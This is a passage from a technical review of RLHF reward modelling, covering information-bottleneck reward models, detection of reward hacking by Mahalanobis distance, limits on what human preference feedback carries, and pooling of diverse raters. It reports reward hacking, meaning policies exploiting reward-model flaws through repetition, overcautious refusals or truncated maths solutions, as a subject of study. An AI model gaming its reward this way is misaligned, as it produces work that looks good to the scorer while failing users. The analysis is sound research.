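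Miao, Zhang and colleagues (*InfoRM*, 2024) tried to prevent reward hacking by training the reward model with a variational information bottleneck, which they describe as filtering out information irrelevant to human preference. Miao, Ding and colleagues (*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, 2025) extended the method and tested it on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

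### How InfoRM scores an answer

InfoRM compresses the output of the language model's final layer into a much shorter code before computing the score. The encoder is a language model with one added layer. As in the method of Alemi and colleagues, it produces means and spreads that define a distribution, and the system draws the code at random from that distribution. The code has 128 numbers (256 in some runs), and the decoder, a small network, turns it into a score.

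Training then minimises, for each comparison in which a rater preferred answer a to answer b,

−log σ(r(a) − r(b)) + λ (K(a) + K(b)).

The first term is the usual preference loss. K(a) is the divergence between the distribution of a's code and a standard normal distribution, and λ again sets the strength of the penalty on rate.

Miao and colleagues define irrelevant information as I(X; Z | Y), the information the code contains about the answers beyond what the rater's choice already provides. Since the code depends only on the answers, this equals I(X; Z) − I(Z; Y). But the training penalty is an upper bound on all of I(X; Z), so it penalizes every bit equally, whether or not that bit helps predict the choice.

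In the 2025 experiments, λ = 0.1 worked best. For the medical assistant's four answers, that is a high price. Suppose raters compare pairs drawn at random from the assistant's usual mix and notice every omission. An ideal code would then face these trade-offs:

| Distinction | Bits gained about each choice | Price at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B from C and D | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| A from B | 0.03 | 0.12 |
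| C from D | 0.0009 | 0.0020 |

Only the first distinction improves the prediction of raters' preferences by more than the penalty for encoding it. The code would merge the harmless answer with the one that omits a fatal drug interaction, even though the raters always see the difference. At λ = 0.01, another value that Miao and colleagues tried, all four answers would stay separate.

### Flagging answers that exploit the reward model

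Miao and colleagues noticed that the codes of hacked answers tend to lie far from those of ordinary answers. As a reference, they took answers that the language model wrote before it was trained on the scores, and computed the mean m of their codes and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a code z from the reference answers is

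D(z) = √((z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m)).

This distance is large for codes that depart from the usual pattern. Suppose a code has two numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a correlation of 0.9. The codes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same ordinary distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.0 and 4.5. The second is larger because the two numbers usually rise and fall together.

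If the reference codes follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a cut-off for outliers. With 128 numbers per code, a typical distance is about 11.3, and 1% of reference answers lie beyond about 13. Miao and colleagues flag answers past this cut-off and track the share of flagged answers during training. The share stayed low until hacking began, then rose sharply, so developers can use it to decide when to stop training.

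They also used the distance D as a penalty, training the language model on r − γD, with γ = 0.1, instead of on the score r alone. They proved that, for a linear scoring layer and under some assumptions about the data, this amounts to using the lowest score that is plausible given the preference data.

The evidence that flagged answers are hacked comes from GPT-4, which looked for severe repetition, overcautious refusals of ordinary questions, and straying from the topic. A fluent answer that leaves out a fatal interaction has none of these faults. The distance is also computed only from an answer's code, so if C and D share a code, they are equally far from the reference answers and the distance can't distinguish them.

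### Better scores and evidence of filtering

In the original simulations, Miao and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. When they trained a language model on the scores of a smaller, ordinary reward model, the smaller model's scores kept rising while the larger model's eventually fell. When they used InfoRM instead, both scores kept rising, even after they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons.

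In the 2025 experiments, Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers from language models trained with different reward models. On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM beat an ordinary reward model by 58.5% to 13.9% with Llama2-7B and by 75.5% to 8.6% with Mistral-7B, with ties making up the rest. The ordinary reward model did better against InfoRM when combined with the standard safeguard, a penalty that keeps the language model's word probabilities close to their original values. On harmlessness prompts, InfoRM alone lost to this combination with two of the four language models, by 37.8% to 29.7% with Qwen2.5-7B and by 27.3% to 25.1% with Llama3-8B. Adding the distance penalty to InfoRM turned both losses into wins.

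InfoRM also ranked answers more accurately than an ordinary reward model on four benchmarks of unfamiliar data. The improvement ranged from 0.4 to 6.2 points across all four language models. On test data from the same source as the training data, the two were about equally accurate in most cases.

These results show that the bottleneck often produces a better reward model, but they don't show what it discards. Noise in the code makes it harder for a network to memorise its training data, which could improve the scores even if the network lost both relevant and irrelevant information. Miao and colleagues' main evidence for filtering is that language models trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers. That suggests less bias towards length, but the researchers did not measure whether length could still be recovered from the code.

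Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant a feature they know to be irrelevant. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, added "Yes, you are right." to one answer in 40% of their training pairs. In 70% of those pairs, they added it to the preferred answer. They then tested reward models on pairs where the rejected answer contained the phrase. An ordinary reward model ranked 82.6% of these pairs correctly, and InfoRM ranked 87.2% correctly. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, planted a different opening phrase in 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. On test data from the same source, this lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 11.4 points and InfoRM's by 4.0.

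InfoRM therefore relies less on some spurious features, but its objective does not explain why, because a spurious feature predicts the label just as a relevant one does. If Yang and colleagues planted the phrase independently in each answer, then when only one answer contained it, that answer was the preferred one about 94% of the time. The phrase would then be highly relevant by the bottleneck's measure, and an ideal code at λ = 0.1 would have kept it. The same code would discard the fatal omission, which raters care about but which rarely affects their choices. The bottleneck removes whatever adds too little to the prediction of the recorded choices, so "preference-irrelevant" is a misleading name for what it discards.

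### Naming what to drop

Li and colleagues make a related objection: general compression cannot guarantee the removal of a bias that the objective never mentions. Their own method, DIR, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, has no general penalty on rate. Instead, the developer names a bias b, such as which of the two answers is longer, and training aims to maximise

I(choice; answers) − α I(choice; b),

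where "choice" is the reward model's predicted choice and α sets the strength of the penalty.

The second term is hard to compute, so Li and colleagues bound it using the data-processing inequality. The predicted choice is computed from the model's internal vectors for the two answers, so it cannot contain more information about b than those vectors do. A second network predicts b from the difference between the vectors. The penalty is the average log probability that this network gives to the true b, minus the average it gives to values of b taken from other pairs. If the network does no better than chance, the penalty is zero. If it is right 90% of the time, with matching confidence and two equally common values of b, the penalty is 1.27 bits. The true information is only 0.53 bits, but an overestimate is acceptable when the aim is to reduce the information to zero. Training alternates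 between improving the second network and changing the reward model so that the network predicts b less accurately.

DIR nearly removed a learned bias toward formatting. Li and colleagues added a small number of training pairs in which the preferred answer differed only in having bold type or a list. An ordinary reward model then preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. With DIR the rates were 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. Of four scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, three rose by 6.5 to 8.7 points and one fell from 98.3% to 93.0%.

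The effect on length was much smaller. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.533 to 0.468, so length still accounted for 22% of the variation in scores, compared with 28% before. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, since longer answers can be better because they contain more. The bias did not come from preferred answers being longer on average in the training data, where they averaged 623 tokens and rejected answers averaged 707.

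When a developer names a bias for the system to discard, the system may also discard anything closely tied to it. In the earlier example, safety warnings always came with the heading "Important", which a developer might reasonably name as a bias. But a code that records the warning also reveals the heading, so DIR would penalise both. Length poses a similar problem for the medical assistant. D is C without the advice to ask a pharmacist, so D is shorter, and any code that separates them helps the second network predict which is longer.

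### When compression weakens relevant features

In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla examined which features survive the bottleneck. They trained reward models on safety-oriented preference data at several values of λ, then trained sparse autoencoders on the internal vectors just before and just after the bottleneck. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a long learned list, and people can often tell what a feature stands for. They found that the spurious features disappeared entirely, but the safety-relevant features also weakened. Ordinary reward models had a higher mean score on RewardBench than models with the best bottleneck setting.

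The complete loss of spurious features is the most direct evidence that the bottleneck filters them out, because it concerns the code itself and not just the scores. The same comparison shows that the bottleneck also weakens features that matter. The decoder can compensate by giving a weakened feature a larger weight, but this also amplifies the noise in the code, so cases that differ only in a very weak feature are nearly merged.

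The lower RewardBench mean is harder to interpret because it combines several kinds of task. Liu and Shukla describe the compressed models as highly specialised safety auditors that had become worse at judging general preferences, so the lower mean does not necessarily mean that they judged safety less well. By contrast, Miao and colleagues found that InfoRM scored higher on RewardBench than ordinary reward models with all four language models. Liu and Shukla used safety-oriented training data, while Miao and colleagues used data on both helpfulness and harmlessness, which may explain part of the difference.

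The clearest practical failure occurred in mathematics. Yang and colleagues trained reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, then used each to train a language model. The table includes their own method, CausalRM. Each cell shows the result on problems from the same sources as the training data, then the result on problems from other sources.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Problems solved after training |
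|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9%, 83.0% | 67.8%, 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1%, 82.5% | 48.0%, 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1%, 85.6% | 74.0%, 89.6% |

Before this training, the language model solved 66.9% and 80.0% of the problems. InfoRM ranked pairs almost as well as the ordinary reward model, but the language model trained on its scores got much worse. Yang and colleagues found that the trained model often cut its solutions short and left out the box that should contain the final answer. The grading program had no answer to check in those cases, so part of the drop came from missing answers rather than a loss of mathematical ability.

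They did not test why InfoRM failed to discourage this. One possible explanation is that nearly all the solutions in the training pairs, correct or not, contained the box. Its presence would then not have helped predict which solution was preferred, so the bottleneck would have favored discarding it. Training an ordinary reward model would not have encouraged it to learn about the box either, but would not have penalized it for keeping what the language model already represented. If this is right, the box was "irrelevant" only because it hardly varied in the training data, and it became relevant as soon as the language model began to leave it out.

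Removing the bottleneck doesn't guarantee that a reward model will keep such distinctions. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that when ordinary reward models were further trained on narrow sets of preferences, the angle between the internal vectors for sound and harmful content fell from 27.6 to 3.5 degrees in a model built on Llama. The angle shrank whether the new preferences favoured harm or merely politeness. If the vectors have equal length, this change makes the distance between them about eight times smaller, and reduces the largest possible gap in score for given weights by the same factor. These vectors come from the last token, which the model uses to compute its score. The angle between vectors averaged over all the tokens shrank by at most 8.5 degrees, so the network still represented much of a distinction that its scores had almost lost.

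### Keeping discarded features in a second code

CausalRM's encoder separates features into two codes instead of simply discarding some of them. One code has 128 numbers and the other has 512, and only the shorter one affects the score. Another network is trained to reconstruct the language model's original vector from both codes together, which encourages the longer code to hold what the shorter one leaves out. An adversarial network is trained to predict raters' choices from the longer code, while the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail. Training also penalizes the rate of both codes.

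Yang and colleagues call the features in the shorter code causal, but the training objective does not ensure that they are. A spurious feature predicts choices in the training data, so the adversary pushes it out of the longer code and towards the shorter one, which determines the score. Only the rate penalty helps keep it out of the shorter code. Yang and colleagues prove that the method can identify the relevant features under certain conditions, including enough variation in the data, but developers cannot easily check whether real preference data meet those conditions.

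The experimental evidence is more convincing. The planted phrase lowered CausalRM's accuracy by only 1.7 points, compared with 4.0 for InfoRM. When Yang and colleagues grouped mathematical solutions by length, CausalRM's average scores for the groups had a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.14 for a single-code version equivalent to InfoRM. CausalRM's scores also changed more than those of the other reward models when the researchers altered the final answer. This last result matters because a reward model could also be unaffected by length and planted phrases if its scores barely responded to anything.

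Compression still contributed to these results. Without the rate penalties, CausalRM's accuracy on the test with the planted phrase fell from 70.6% to 46.0%, which is worse than guessing.

### Naming what to keep

A developer can also list the distinctions the score should depend on. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* introduces reward models that first estimate a set of concepts people can understand and then compute the score from those estimates. For the medical assistant, one concept might be whether the answer deals with dangerous drug interactions. C and D would then get different codes even if the difference hardly ever affected raters' choices, as long as the system had learned to recognise the concept. Anything missing from the list cannot affect the score, so an incomplete list merges cases just as a bottleneck does. However, people can read the list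 and object to what it leaves out.

The system has to learn each concept from labelled examples, which are expensive, so *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* proposes requesting the labels with the highest expected information gain. On UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, this sped up concept learning without making the predicted preferences less accurate. But expected information gain doesn't account for how much a mistake would matter, so the system may seldom request labels about an omission as rare as D's unless it already has some indication that something is wrong.

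*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) argues that asking people to rate several dimensions, besides being costly, makes their judgments more subjective and variable. It instead finds features with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's internal vectors. This method avoids a fixed list of dimensions but can find only distinctions that the model already represents.

A named part of a model also doesn't necessarily measure what its name suggests. *Do reward models encode what their labels claim* describes an audit of ArmoRM, a reward model that combines 19 separate scores with names such as helpfulness, safety and honesty. On two datasets built for structured evaluation, 17 or 18 of the 19 scores predicted human judgments better than chance, but only one did on a dataset of more natural conversations.

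## Distinctions lost before a model is trained

A reward model learns from recorded judgments, and some distinctions are never recorded. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models how a person's values become data in two steps. The values lead to a judgment about a particular case, which the person then expresses as feedback. Someone who cares about patients' safety may have only a minute to read two answers, so their judgment reflects only part of what they care about. If the form then accepts only "first" or "second", a strong objection and a slight preference produce the same record.

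Each step has a capacity, the largest number of bits about its input that it can pass on. By the data-processing inequality, the feedback cannot carry more information about the person's values than the smaller of the two capacities.

### A lower limit on error

Suppose a person has one of M equally likely value systems, and a program has to guess which one from feedback that carries at most C bits. Cao finds the smallest possible error with Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing from incomplete information:

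1. Before the feedback, the uncertainty is log₂ M bits. The feedback removes at most C, so at least log₂ M − C bits remain.
2. Let e be the probability that the guess is wrong. Someone who knows the guess needs at most one bit to learn whether it is right and, if it is wrong, at most log₂ M more to learn the true value system. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + e log₂ M.
3. Combining the two gives e ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M.

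If each mistake costs at least L, the average loss is at least

L × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M),

or zero if this is negative. With 1,024 possible value systems (10 bits), a capacity of 4 bits and a loss of 1 for each mistake, the average loss is at least 1 − 5/10 = 0.5. If the feedback is a single choice between two answers, it carries at most one bit, and the limit rises to 0.8.

The formula does not include the size of the dataset. Cao assumes that each piece of feedback comes with a fresh draw of values, as if from a new person. A million records from other people can teach the program how to interpret feedback, but the limit applies even to the best possible interpretation.

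More data helps when many labels concern the same values. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves a similar bound in which the information from separate labels adds up. If one person gives two pieces of feedback with 4 bits of information each, the limit in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and with three pieces it disappears. Cao's conclusion that extra labels cannot overcome the limit therefore applies when a system gets one brief judgment from each of many people with unrelated values, but not when people share the values or the system can question the same person repeatedly.

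The bound also assumes that choosing the wrong value system always causes a loss of at least L, but many value systems differ only slightly. Suppose a value system is a ranking of seven goods, and the loss is the share of the 21 pairs that the program puts in the wrong order. There are 5,040 rankings, or 12.3 bits, but two of them may differ in a single pair, so a mistake may mean a loss of only 1/21. With 4 bits of capacity, the guaranteed loss is only 0.03. Considering only rankings that differ in many pairs can give a larger figure, but there are fewer of those, so it takes fewer bits to tell them apart. People's values probably resemble the rankings more than 1,024 separate alternatives. Value systems are also unlikely to be equally common, which makes the right one easier to guess.

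### Gaps that raters overlook

In Xing's model, the information in a label depends on the rater's attention. If Δ is the gap in value that the rater would see after careful thought, the rater chooses the better answer with probability σ(βΔ), where β measures attention. (The full model adds a term for habits such as favouring the first answer.) An even split between two answers can then mean that they are about equally good or that they differ greatly in a way few raters notice.

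Suppose raters compare the medical assistant's harmless answer C with D, which omits a fatal drug interaction. They notice the omission 13% of the time and otherwise choose at random, so they pick C in 56.5% of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices gives a gap of 0.26 points, although the real gap is 10. By Xing's bound, it takes at least 48 comparisons to identify the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error. A million more comparisons would leave almost no doubt about which answer is better, but the estimated gap would still be about 0.26.

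Inattention also makes Cao's capacity hard to measure. The second step is easy to bound, since a choice between two answers carries at most one bit, but the first happens in the rater's head. Xing proves that choice probabilities alone cannot separate the value of an answer from the attention raters paid to it. A developer could plant flaws of known seriousness and count how often raters catch them, or record how long raters take. Such a measurement would hold only for similar flaws and working conditions, and Cao's capacity also depends on how values vary in the population. Cao leaves measuring it to future work, so the 4 bits in the example are only an illustration.

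### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Even a perfectly attentive rater's comparisons may not fully determine the reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions fit the same data when the data are unlimited. In their setting, a reward function gives a number to each step of a process, and raters compare whole sequences of steps by their discounted totals. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same decisions.

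One harmless ambiguity is when the reward arrives. Suppose a patient is examined and then recovers, and each later step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. One reward function gives 0 for the examination and 10 for the recovery, for a total of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Another gives 4.5 for the examination and takes 5 off whatever follows it, so the recovery earns 5 and the total is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. The totals also match if the patient dies after the examination, because the bonus and the discounted deduction cancel. We therefore can't tell from comparisons of complete treatments whether people value the examination itself or only what it leads to, but both reward functions lead to the same choice of treatment. Comparisons that include unfinished treatments can distinguish the two functions.

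The harmful ambiguity arises when raters always choose the better outcome, because their choices then show only how the outcomes rank. Suppose a full recovery is worth 4, a partial recovery 2 and death −10. A safe treatment always brings a partial recovery, while a risky one fully cures 80% of patients and kills the rest. The risky treatment is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 on average, so the safe one is better. If death were worth −1, the outcomes would rank the same, but the risky treatment would be worth 3.0 and a system using these values would choose it.

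With unlimited data, raters' mistakes can resolve this ambiguity, because the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If a rater picks the wrong answer because its flaw is hidden, for example, the mistake is not evidence of a small gap.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, apply the point to language models. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another improves the wording on two prompts. Counting wins favours the second model, because each improvement counts once, however important it is. They prove that no training method that uses only choices between answers can always find the model its developer would prefer. They also note that real datasets usually contain one comparison per pair, which doesn't show how often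 raters would choose each answer.

Their remedy is to ask labellers how much an improvement is worth in money. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgments, and each judgment took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. The comparison favours the first model because it was trained on the kind of judgment used in the test, but it shows that the amounts are more than noise. However, the labellers did not pay these amounts, and a labeller who overlooks an omission will offer nothing to have it corrected.

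### Pooling a majority and a minority

Datasets usually combine many people's choices without recording who made them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed and any passing lapse of judgment.

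Their example is an assistant for students applying to college in the United States, where low-income students can get a Pell Grant. Suppose 80% of the students who give feedback have high incomes. Answer M mentions the grant, and answer N gives essay advice instead. The values below are hypothetical.

| Answer | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average value | Share who choose it |
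|---|---|---|---|---|
| M: mentions the grant | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 20% |
| N: essay advice | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |

M is better on average, but a reward model trained on these choices scores N 1.39 points higher. If low-income students valued M at 1 instead of 10, N would be better on average and the choices would be the same. No method can use the choices alone to distinguish these two populations, so none can always find the answer with the higher average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds in general, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair.

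With more than two answers, they show that standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count. This is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof:

1. When the model fits the data as well as possible, the average win rate it predicts for each answer equals the real one. Otherwise, raising or lowering that answer's score would improve the fit.
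2. An answer's predicted win rate rises with its score.
3. So the answer with the higher score is the one with the higher real win rate.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each answer any score. *Direct Preference Optimization*, which has no separate reward model, follows the same rule, according to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025).

Because the Borda count averages over opponents, the ranking of two answers can depend on which others are in the dataset. Suppose developers add answer P, a confusing list of grant rules. Everyone prefers M to P, but low-income students still prefer P to N. If the dataset contains four nearly identical copies of P, N wins 80% of its comparisons, while M wins 20% of those against N and all of those against the copies, for an average of 84%. M now scores higher than N, though no student's preferences have changed.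 Halpern and colleagues note that language models often produce many versions of one answer, so the number of copies may depend more on the model that wrote them than on anyone's preferences.

Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues show that the scores then follow the Copeland rule, which counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority vote. The copies of P no longer put M ahead of N, but the data no longer contain the low-income students' preferences, and the labels would be the same if every student had a high income.

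The Borda count can also go wrong when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, three answers are worth 2, 1 and 0, and raters find some differences easier to see than others. If they prefer the best answer to each of the others 60% of the time, and the middle answer to the worst 88% of the time, the middle answer wins 64% of its comparisons on average and the best only 60%. The reward model therefore ranks the middle answer first.

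Pooling can leave the ranking unchanged. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context affects every answer in the same random way, standard preference learning usually ranks answers by their average value. Problems arise when features matter much more to some people than to others. Giving little weight to strong preferences is not always bad, because a rule that followed them closely would let a small group of fanatics decide.

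In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much pooling users' comparisons can reduce average value in the worst case. In their model, each user gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by a Bradley-Terry formula with strength β. If each user makes one comparison, then for any method there is some population in which the best average value is about β/2 times what the method achieves. With β = 5, users pick an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, yet a method may achieve only about 40% of the best possible average value.

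Nash learning matches this limit. It trains a model to write answers that no other model's answers would beat more than half the time, and it doesn't need a single score for each answer. The worst case for ordinary reward models is at least about twice as bad, and it can grow exponentially with β when training also keeps the language model close to its original behaviour, as developers usually do. These worst cases do not show how much value is lost with typical datasets.

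### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a distribution of scores instead of one number, and call this distributional preference learning. In the simpler version, the model predicts a mean μ and a spread s for each answer, and the probability that a rater prefers a to b is

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²)),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number. Training fits the means and spreads to the recorded choices. A wide spread suggests that something missing from the input affects how people judge the answer. Unlike the uncertainty that comes from having few data, it does not shrink as the dataset grows.

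The researchers tested the method on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The models did not see which instruction applied, but the method detected that the combined data mixed two standards. When the researchers trained on both parts together, the answers themselves explained 0.53 of the variation in scores, compared with 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone.

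They also used prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful help, and measured how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one. The second version of their method assigns a probability to each of several possible scores for an answer. Its cautious form ranks answers by the first percentile of their score distributions.

| Reward model trained on both parts | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
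|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious ranking, since ranking by the mean did worse than the standard model. Caution works here because the two groups of raters disagree most about answers that are helpful but harmful. It could backfire in the college example, even if the model somehow learned the true means and spreads. M would have a mean of 2 and a spread of 4, and N a mean of 0.8 and a spread of 0.4. The first percentiles of the fitted normal distributions would be −7.3 for M and −0.1 for N, so a cautious system would avoid mentioning the grant because only some students need it badly. The spread shows that people disagree about an answer, but not who disagrees or why.

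### Recording where disagreement comes from

Researchers working on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems reflect a variety of values, are increasingly collecting different data. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a pair of answers on which raters split evenly. If the choices are anonymous, they look the same whether each rater chose at random, half the raters firmly preferred each answer, or nobody had a preference and the form forced a choice.

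Asking raters the same question twice shows which preferences are firm. If two raters disagree half the time and a single rater also changes their choice half the time, the split contains no lasting differences between people. If raters never change their choice, the whole split is lasting. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two rates measures lasting disagreement exactly, and that letting raters decline to choose identifies the third case. They tested this only on simulated data, and the proof assumes that a rater's two choices are independent given who the rater is. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it would seem more certain than they are. Lasting disagreement may also come from differences in knowledge. A pharmacist may always spot a missing drug warning that other raters overlook, even though they all want the patient to live.

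If a dataset records who made each choice, developers can model people separately. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a system that learns a reward function for each rater as a weighted mixture of shared components, then treats these reward functions as potential members of a jury. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, used a language model to describe each rater's values from examples of their judgments. The descriptions kept more than 70% of the information in the examples that helped predict the rater's other judgments. Grouping raters by these descriptions also predicted their judgments far better than using the same number of demographic groups. Recording only a rater's age or income would therefore lose much of what distinguishes their judgments from those of other raters.

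Some differences between people should be left out of the score, because a system that represented every rater faithfully would also represent those who, like the sadist in Sen's example, enjoy cruelty. *Position* (2026) argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws. It supports the criticism of averaging but argues that developers should first set non-negotiable limits, even though these would exclude many actual preferences.

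Knowing who made each choice also doesn't reveal how much was at stake for them. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that existing pluralistic methods generally allow people to have different preferences but assume that those preferences are equally strong. Such a method could learn that low-income students want to hear about the grant, but it would give their need the same weight as other students' mild preference for essay advice.

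## Whether a few dimensions can carry human preferences

A dimension is a quality that an answer can have more or less of, such as clarity or humour, and people can differ in how much weight they give it. If people's choices depended on only a few dimensions, a value representation could keep those and discard the rest. Several recent studies of preference data seem to support this.

### Twenty-one reasons for choosing an answer

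Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, started from Chatbot Arena, a public collection of 33,000 conversations in which users compared answers from two language models. They kept the 18,319 that had a single question in English and a clear winner, then reduced them to a short list of reasons:

1. GPT-4o saw each question, both answers and the user's choice, and named the most likely "stylistic" reasons for the choice. This gave 4,469 different labels.
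2. GPT-4o grouped labels with similar meanings into 230 categories.
3. The researchers kept the categories that applied to at least 1% of the comparisons, which left 21.

Clarity applied to 48% of comparisons, thoroughness to 39% and accuracy to 29%. The rarest category on the list, efficiency, applied to 1.1%.

Vodrahalli and colleagues report that the 21 categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals, but their method never compares individuals. The categories contain only 2,752 of the 4,469 labels, or 62%, so the 89% presumably weights each label by how often it occurs. If so, it is the share of GPT-4o's explanations that fit one of the categories. Broad categories such as "clarity" make a high share easier to reach, and the figure does not measure how well the categories predict anyone's choices.

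The researchers also showed 50 new people 20 comparisons each, told them which answer most people preferred, and asked them why. The options were GPT-4o's reason, four reasons drawn from wider pools, and "other". People picked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" 8.35% of the time. They also favoured GPT-4o's reason over random reasons from the same topic. The categories therefore seem to apply across topics, although humour hardly mattered in computer science. The explanations are plausible, but the participants were guessing at other people's motives rather than explaining their own choices.

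None of the 21 categories is safety or honesty, and the 1% cut-off would exclude many rare dangers. A category needs about 183 of the 18,319 pairs to stay on the list. If the pairs were drawn at random from the medical assistant's usual mix, answer D, which omits a fatal drug interaction, would appear in about 37. The omission would be excluded even if every user noticed it and GPT-4o named it every time.

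### Directions inside a language model

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for dimensions in a model's internal vectors. They used 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's vector from the preferred answer's. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on.

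Each direction can serve as the weights of a linear scoring layer. The analysis doesn't determine which end of a direction is better, so Luo and colleagues used 50 directions and their opposites, giving 100 scoring layers that they call a decomposed reward model. The vectors had 2,048 numbers in the smaller of their two main models and 4,096 in the larger. They don't report what share of the variance the 50 directions explain, but accuracy stopped improving beyond about 100 layers.

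Five categories from a benchmark, including humour and scientific rigour, stood in for new users. Five comparisons from each category were used to set the weight of each layer. The table shows how often the resulting scores ranked the remaining pairs correctly.

| Scoring method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| One trained layer, no adjustment | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| 100 random layers (better of two kinds), adjusted | 84.8% | 87.5% |
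| 100 layers from principal components, adjusted | 90.0% | 93.1% |

The principal components did best, but in the smaller model random directions gave most of the improvement. On the safety part of another benchmark, one kind of random direction did slightly better than the principal components in both models, although the gaps were smaller than the variation between runs. The "users" were categories of text, and the test didn't include any new person's choices.

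The method also makes little use of what people chose. Reversing a rater's choice changes the sign of the difference between the vectors but not its contribution to the spread around zero. The choices affect the directions only through the average difference, which principal component analysis subtracts. The directions therefore mostly describe how the answers in the dataset differ, whether or not people care about those differences.

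Luo and colleagues offer a derivation that connects the directions to preference learning, though they call the connection approximate. It sets the gradient of the preference loss, with a penalty on large weights, to zero and obtains

cΣw = 2λw,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences, λ is positive and c comes from approximating the logistic function. This would make w a principal component. But c is −1/4, and a covariance matrix cannot have negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is w = 0. Even so, the first component ranked pairs about as well as a trained layer. One likely explanation is that the vectors came from models that were already reward models, so much of their variance concerned the score.

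Studies using sparse autoencoders give more direct evidence that a few features predict recorded choices. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the preference signal in six datasets. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found a similar pattern in seven datasets.

### Would complex values take too many demonstrations?

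*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that human values can be learned only if they have few dimensions. Its author suggests that evolution compressed human motivation into a few narrow channels so that small genetic changes could adjust behaviour. On this view, compression makes human values learnable and, as a by-product, inconsistent. The author is confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

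The numbers come from a theorem by Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A learner watches an expert whose reward is a weighted sum of k known features. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The learner estimates how much of each feature the expert accumulates over time, then finds a policy with nearly the same totals. To do at most ε worse than the expert, with a chance of failure of at most δ, it is enough to see

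m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, this gives 120 million demonstrations for 10 features and 21 billion for 1,000. The post gives at least 20 billion for complex values and concludes that learning them would be hopeless.

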